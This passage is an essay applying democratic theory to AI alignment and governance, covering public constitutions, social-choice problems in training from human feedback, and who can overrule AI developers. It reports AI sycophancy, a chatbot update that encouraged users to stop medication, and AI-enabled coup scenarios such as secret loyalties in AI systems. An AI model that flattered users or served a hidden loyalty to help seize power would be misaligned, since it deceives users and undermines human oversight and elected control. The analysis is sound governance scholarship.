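Anthis and colleagues also tested the method on 746 real people, who compared three ways of taking part. Participants preferred having an agent represent them to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most people's favorite option was to join the discussion themselves, although the other four members were AI agents playing invented people. Representation by an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap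 in perceived fairness. These results show how participants felt about the processes, but not what they jointly wanted.

Participants also changed their views during the process, and did so more when they took part directly than when an agent represented them. An agent that interviews someone and later argues for them may defend a view they would have given up after hearing the other side. The interview could also change their mind, since chatbots can be persuasive. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say rather than replace them.

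### Arrow and Sen in the training of AI

Even when people have settled views, those views can be hard to combine. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to this method. In one example, the raters' majority preferences among three answers form a cycle, so two companies with identical raters could train different models if they used different voting rules. Mishra wanted developers to publish their rules.

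Mishra also used a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. In Mishra's example, two people, here called Ann and Bob, disagree about what a chatbot should say about a political party. Ann's first choice is for it to call the party's agenda complicated, her second is for it to call the party fascist, and her last is for it to deny that the party is fascist. Bob's first choice is the denial, followed by "complicated" and then "fascist". If Ann has the right to choose between "fascist" and the denial, and Bob has the right to choose between the denial and "complicated", her choice rules out the denial and his rules out "complicated". That leaves "fascist", even though both of them prefer "complicated".

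Mishra concluded that any AI trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some way. Neither theorem proves this, because both show only that problems arise for some combinations of preferences. A developer can also accept a rule that breaks one of Arrow's conditions, as every election does. Sen's problem is less serious if Ann and Bob can get different answers, and Mishra recommended building models for particular groups. But some decisions cannot vary by user, such as whether a chatbot will help anyone make a weapon.

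More recent work uses voting theory to compare methods instead of looking for a perfect one. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat an AI system as a rule that turns people's preferences into outcomes, and ask which standards of fairness it meets. They also want the public to have a say long before training ends, including in whether to build a system, what data to use and what goals to train it for. These decisions take different forms. For instance, choosing a list of principles is like electing a committee, which does not require a single ranking of all the options.

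A method called generative social choice uses this difference. Suppose 100 people want five statements to represent their opinions. The method is meant to produce a list where no group of 20 people would all prefer the same missing statement to every statement on the list. This gives minorities of that size a place on the list without pretending that all 100 people agree. But if the five statements conflict, the list doesn't determine which one a chatbot should follow when it has to give a single answer.

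Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council with expert advice could decide how much weight each group's preferences should get, but they do not propose particular procedures. Someone would still have to decide who sits on the council. Schumpeter's definition of democracy also left open a similar question, that of who counts as the people.

### Why a summary should not replace a vote

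Language models can now summarize the opinions that large numbers of people express in their own words. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, welcome such summaries but argue against treating them as binding decisions, because they consider the collective will indeterminate. Different counting rules give different results, as Riker stressed, and what people say they want also depends on how they are asked. For example, citizens may vote one way in secret and another in public, and neither vote is obviously the real one. Revel and Pénigaud compare a good summary to a compass, which helps people find their way without choosing their route.

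In a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov, a computer called Multivac interviews one voter and then decides who will govern. Revel and Pénigaud consider a real system of this kind, which might interview everyone and record their wishes in far more detail than a ballot could. They would still keep elections. Anyone can understand that each person has one vote, but it is hard to check whether a language model gave everyone's words equal weight. A model also cannot be accountable for its choices, since it can produce plausible reasons for almost any result and bears no moral responsibility. If people came to think of it as wiser than themselves, they might stop questioning it.

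Better tools for inspecting AI could weaken the argument about checking. Elections can also be hard to check, since most voters could not explain the formulas that some countries use to turn votes into seats. The worry about deference would remain even if a summary were perfectly accurate, because a government that claimed to know exactly what the people wanted could accuse its opponents of resisting the people. Revel and Pénigaud believe that democratic institutions must still try to track the people's will, even though nobody can locate it. A minimalist can reject that belief and reach the same conclusion, because a summary does not let citizens remove anyone from office.

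### Ideals instead of preferences

Some researchers think developers should not try to follow the public's preferences at all. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people say they want accurate answers but tend to reward answers that agree with them, so models trained on their ratings learn to flatter. They add that common attitudes can be harmful. In a survey in Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, so an AI that followed local opinion might help people arrange bribes.

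Kazeev and Phan would train AI to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Models could still adapt to their users' language and customs, and to genuine disagreements such as whether to prioritize economic growth or conservation. They answer the objection that this is undemocratic by arguing that a legitimate process can produce bad rules. Schumpeter made the same point with his example of a democracy that burns witches. Kazeev and Phan add that training on "aggregate preference" means following whichever raters a company happened to pay. Mishra reported that about half of OpenAI's raters were from the Philippines and Bangladesh.

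These criticisms apply more to ratings than to consultations. Americans whom Anthropic asked for principles chose truthfulness, honesty and obedience to the law, which are close to the limits that Kazeev and Phan propose. People may reward flattery in the moment and still vote against it when they think about how an AI should behave. Kazeev and Phan describe their limits as what people aspire to when they reflect, and asking people is one way to test that. But both their ideals and the public's principles leave many trade-offs open.

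### What a consultation can do

A developer can learn from a consultation without believing in a collective will. The public's constitution had a principle specifically about access for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own constitution lacked. The model trained on the public's constitution later showed a comparatively large drop in bias about disability, although the experiment cannot prove that this principle caused it. The suggestion was useful to a developer who had overlooked the subject, whether it came from a majority or from one person.

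Consultations can also find points of wide agreement. Anthropic's process set a stricter standard than a simple majority of participants, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. The researchers multiplied the two groups' shares of agreement, so no statement could pass unless at least 72 percent of each group agreed with it. On the median statement, the gap between the shares of voters who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points, and the choice of counting rule matters much less when opinion is that lopsided.

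Wide agreement is especially useful for ruling things out. If nearly everyone rejects a chatbot that bullies its users, developers have a good reason to prevent bullying, even without a complete ranking of everything a chatbot might do. Pettit's idea of a common good is similar.

Developers still need to describe the results accurately. Huang and colleagues avoided claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public, and they noted that other countries might choose different principles. A company can truthfully report that most of the Americans it asked wanted an impartial chatbot, but it would go too far if it announced that the public had chosen the chatbot's constitution.

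The advice is weakest on trade-offs, where developers may need it most. Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants discuss the principles, showing them examples of a model's behavior, and asking them to judge particular cases. Asking people what the chatbot should tell the woman with the violent husband would teach developers more than asking whether it should be helpful, but would probably also reveal more disagreement.

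## What would a minimalist ask of those who control AI?

A minimalist defines democracy as the power to choose and remove rulers, and so would worry less about whose values a chatbot holds than about who can dismiss or overrule the people who set them. Consulting the public about an AI does not give the public that power, because the company can still decide for itself what to do with the answers. Schumpeter and Przeworski built their theories to explain states, so applying them to AI companies takes some inference. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, 2022) makes the link directly, using Schumpeter to criticize an experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

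### A rule that won the vote

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to share out money in a way people would vote for. In each round of a game, four players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided it among them. One player usually started with more coins than the others.

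Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and gives 5, while the other three have 2 coins each and give them all. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar rules would divide it very differently:

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the coins each player gave | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player gave | 2.5 | 5.0 |

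The researchers first trained simulated players to imitate real ones. The system then learned by trial and error which divisions won the most votes from the simulated players. Its rule resembled the third rule in the table, except that it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. New groups of people then played under this rule and one of the other three, and voted on which to play again. The system's rule won 66 percent of the votes against equal shares, 61 percent against the second rule and 54.5 percent against the third. When the players' starting coins were most unequal, it did no better than the third rule.

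Sætra and his coauthors object to calling this democratic. In Schumpeter's theory, politicians lead and voters choose among them, so a system that only looks for the most popular policy leaves out political leadership. They say it also leaves out the organized groups that Dahl emphasized and the discussion that deliberative democrats want.

Part of the experiment was closer to Schumpeter's theory than this criticism suggests. The researchers trained 61 former players to divide the money and paid them £2 for every vote they won, so they had a personal stake in winning votes, much like Schumpeter's politicians. The AI system beat them with 62 percent of the vote. But the researchers chose the competitors, nobody else could enter, and the players did not know whether a person or a machine was dividing their money.

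The objection about leadership is more persuasive when applied to real governments. A rule for dividing coins covers everything that can happen in the game, but governments face wars, epidemics and other events that rule-makers did not foresee. Przeworski used the same fact to explain why rivals take turns in office instead of signing a permanent settlement. People who vote once for a policy have no control over whoever decides the questions it leaves open. Koster and colleagues wrote that their results do not support "AI government" and presented the method as a way to design policies that elected representatives could carry out.

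*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have also applied similar methods to auctions and taxes. One system, the AI Economist, set taxes in a simulated economy to maximize total income multiplied by a measure of equality. Its designers picked that goal without a vote. A minimalist could accept such a system as an adviser to a finance minister, because voters could still remove the government that took its advice.

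### Democracy without the politics

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think many people who write about AI and democracy would prefer a democracy without politics. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell explains that the most popular proposal is to have a random, representative group of citizens politely discuss a question. His example is an OpenAI call for experiments in democratic decision-making. The company suggested that such groups might decide when an AI should criticize public figures, but it did not intend the first results to be binding. It did not offer the groups a say in when to release new models or who should get the profits.

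Farrell draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation*. Some of the writers Pitkin discussed wanted an assembly to resemble the nation as a map resembles the land. She replied that such an assembly only provides information. The public has not authorized it to act on their behalf and cannot hold it accountable. A randomly selected group may tell OpenAI what the public would think after some discussion, but the rest of the public cannot instruct or replace its members, who will probably have disbanded before anyone else hears what they decided.

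This is very close to a minimalist's complaint. Farrell hopes democracy can moderate struggles over power enough to bring civil peace, along with greater fairness and some good policies. His hope for civil peace resembles Przeworski's.

Making the group's decisions binding would answer only half of the complaint, because the group would have real power over the company but, like a jury, would never face reelection. A minimalist might prefer a body whose members have to compete for votes, even if it resembled the country less. Parties or other organizations would then have to put up rival candidates, and Farrell and Han want researchers to pay more attention to how AI affects these organizations.

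### When switching is enough

People might not need to vote on an AI's values if they can easily stop using it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares letting the affected people choose those values with leaving the choice to experts in ethics, and examines two kinds of argument for involving the public.

One argument is that the public would choose better. Condorcet proved that large groups can be very reliable under certain conditions. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing the right answer, the majority will choose it about 98 percent of the time. But real voters' judgments are seldom independent, since many follow the same leaders. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. And it could apply to a panel of experts as well as to the public.

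The other argument is that developers may coerce people by imposing values on them. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its owner can use a different assistant or walk to the shop, so the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. If people could hardly shop without that assistant, its maker would be limiting their freedom. Preventing monopolies could therefore protect people from coercion even if experts chose every assistant's values. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment and public input with safeguards against monopolies.

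For an individual user, switching AI assistants can be better than voting. A person who dislikes an assistant can stop using it without persuading a majority, while a voter on the losing side has to keep the government that others chose. But switching does not protect people from how others use AI. A job applicant cannot switch away from the AI that an employer uses to screen applications, and if a chatbot helps someone start an epidemic, other people cannot protect themselves by canceling their subscriptions.

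### Who can overrule a developer?

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that the case for giving the public power is stronger when a decision affects people who cannot reasonably opt out. They propose a scale for how much power a company or government has handed over. At level 0, the organization decides alone. At level 1, the public gives advice. At level 2, the public's decisions take effect unless the organization vetoes or amends them by a procedure set in advance, and at level 3 they are binding. At level 4, the processes for making binding decisions start automatically, for example whenever a company is about to release a new model. At level 5, public bodies also decide when and how to hold these processes.

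They place Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution at level 1. The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts reach level 4, but its broader policy advice is only at level 1. The board was never meant to be representative of the public.

The scale measures power over decisions, not the power to remove the people who make them. Even at level 3, the same executives may run the company for decades while losing an occasional vote. A minimalist would also ask why the company would keep its promise when a decision became expensive. Ovadya and colleagues recognize this problem and ask whether a company can bind itself legally or technically. If it can't, it will obey only as long as obeying serves it better than withdrawing.

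A company's board can usually dismiss its chief executive, and shareholders usually elect the board. This resembles an election, except that votes are allotted by share, so one rich investor can outvote a million users. The formal power to dismiss can also fail. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which shareholders did not elect, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days after most employees threatened to leave. A possible reason, from Przeworski's chapter on how democracy works, is that institutions are fragile when they give a group much less power than it has outside them. OpenAI's employees had no vote on the board, but the company could hardly operate without them.

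| Means of control | Who uses it | What they can do | How it differs from a national election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Voters, through the governments they elect | Impose rules on developers | Voters remove the regulators' political masters, not the developers |
| Switching | Customers | Stop using a product | It does not protect other people |
| Company board | Directors, usually chosen by shareholders | Dismiss executives | Votes usually follow shares |
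| Binding public body | Members, often chosen at random | Overrule particular decisions | The public cannot vote the members out |

Only regulation by an elected government gives nearly all adults an equal vote on who holds the power. A minimalist would therefore want it to take precedence over other means of control, even where customers and boards do most of the daily oversight. Ovadya and colleagues agree that governments are crucial, but they warn that some are undemocratic and that many AI companies operate beyond any single country's control. They also expect companies to act faster than governments can.

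### Complaints and losers' consent

Users often discover problems that a developer missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and people complained online that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. The company withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should not have to rely on social media to report such problems, because it mainly spreads complaints that are funny or shocking. The paper proposes permanent systems that collect reports from anyone an AI affects and look for patterns.

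Their examples include VAERS, an American database of health problems reported after vaccination. One report proves little, but an unusual number of similar reports can reveal a side effect. By contrast, an American agency that collects complaints about banks passes each one to the bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no case in which the agency used the combined complaints to force a wider change.

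They present reporting as a way for citizens to give consent continuously and to withdraw it. This goes too far, because people who file reports can only ask someone else to act. If the developer runs the reporting system, it can ignore the results. An outside body can bring legal or public pressure but cannot change the product itself.

Reports could still help people act together. In Fearon's model, citizens cheated by a ruler cannot coordinate because each sees only their own share. A public count of complaints would show each user how many others had the same problem. Voters or customers could then use whatever power they have to remove those who control the AI.

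Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied whether AI can help people accept decisions they dislike. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour. About half explored a display of other people's likely positions and could hear recordings of those people describing their experiences. Every participant then learned that all three decisions had gone against them. The researchers wanted to measure losers' consent, the losing side's acceptance of a result as legitimate.

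Among participants who had not already told an AI interviewer about their lives and views, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations. It raised willingness to comply by only 0.34, an effect that could more easily be due to chance. Among those who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing.

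The decisions were simulated, and the researchers chose which people to display so that average support matched the result they planned to announce. The display therefore increased trust in results that no real vote had produced. It may help people understand a fair defeat, but a government or company could use the same technique to win acceptance for a decision it had already made.

Participants also gave up nothing by saying they would comply, and they had no next election to wait for. In Przeworski's account, losers accept defeat largely because they may win later. He told Gultasli that he considers a regime legitimate when people see no organized alternative to it. By that standard, even an unpopular AI company could seem legitimate to users who have no other option. A minimalist would ask whether users could replace the company, as well as whether they accepted it.

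### When rulers need fewer people

A government can regulate AI companies on the voters' behalf only if voters can still remove it. Przeworski thought that votes help keep the peace because they show roughly who would win a fight. He quoted Friedrich Engels's description of ballots as "paper stones". Professional armies had already weakened the link between votes and force, but professional soldiers can still refuse to fight.

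*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how relying on soldiers and police restrains governments. Rulers who badly mistreat the groups their soldiers and police come from may face a coup, or find that nobody will defend them against one. Soldiers and police can also disobey particular orders. AI could weaken both restraints by replacing many of these people, and it could help a state predict protests and stop them before they grow.

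Disobedience can do a lot to protect an election result. Suppose a president who has lost an election needs ten commanders to keep him in office, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is only about 11 percent. If the president can give the same orders to machines that always obey him, nobody has a chance to refuse. The exact figure means little because real commanders influence one another, but many people can still stop a plan that needs their cooperation.

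Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, names the leaders of AI projects as possible culprits alongside heads of state and military officials. These leaders might build secret loyalties into AI systems or keep the most powerful systems for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that outsiders could take over an automated army through a cyberattack. These forecasts concern AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy.

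Rulers also depend on workers, who can strike and whose taxes pay for the state. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state funded by AI revenue to countries funded by oil. A government that doesn't need its citizens' labor has less reason to look after them. The comparison is too simple, since the paper's examples include Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend much of their oil money on their citizens. But a minimalist cares about whether citizens can remove their rulers, and citizens who receive benefits may still be unable to do so.

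None of these works tests Przeworski's model, but it suggests what automation might do. If AI made revolts hopeless, losers would accept almost any terms, so a country could stay peaceful while its rulers stopped leaving office. The same technology could make a fight more attractive to whichever side controlled it. The outcome would depend on who controlled the AI, and people could learn little about that from a vote count.

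Davidson and colleagues recommend closer oversight of advanced AI projects and rules for how governments use AI. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company can control all of those systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries might insist that their rivals keep humans in control of weapons, and asks whether military AI could leave room for human disobedience.

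A minimalist could make the narrower request that military and police AI refuse to keep a defeated government in office. Even this would require a trusted way to tell the AI who had lost. When three people claimed the presidency of Ecuador, human soldiers had no clear answer to that question.

### Are elections too rare and too coarse?

An election every four years seems a poor way to control a technology that companies can change in an afternoon. OpenAI released and withdrew its troublesome update within about a week. Voters also judge a government on everything at once, so it could win comfortably with an AI policy that most of them disliked.

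More frequent elections would help only a little. Przeworski told Gultasli that the Anti-Federalists, who opposed the proposed American constitution in the 1780s, wanted one-year terms for some offices because they feared elites would capture power. Even annual elections would be too slow to deal with a dangerous AI update.

A minimalist can answer that voters do not need to make these decisions themselves. Przeworski points out that voters decide even ordinary laws only indirectly, by electing the legislatures that pass them. Schumpeter wanted politicians to leave many decisions to specialists. An agency could inspect AI systems every day and order a company to withdraw one within hours, under a law that the legislature can change. Voters would judge the politicians responsible for the agency. Politicians who expect that judgment may also act before the election, as Kennedy did over Vietnam.

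This answer addresses the complaint about speed better than the complaint about coarseness. If few people base their vote on AI, politicians have little to fear from supervising it badly. Elections also exclude people in other countries whom an AI system affects. Their own governments can restrict its use at home, but may have little influence over what a foreign company builds.

Delegation also works only while a later government can reverse what an earlier one did. If ministers set a bad rule for chatbots, voters can replace them, and the new ministers can change the rule. But new ministers may be unable to take back control of a police force or an army that runs on AI that only its supplier can direct. A minimalist would therefore accept a good deal of fast, expert decision-making about AI but firmly oppose any step that would leave the next elected government unable to overrule those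 who control the AI.
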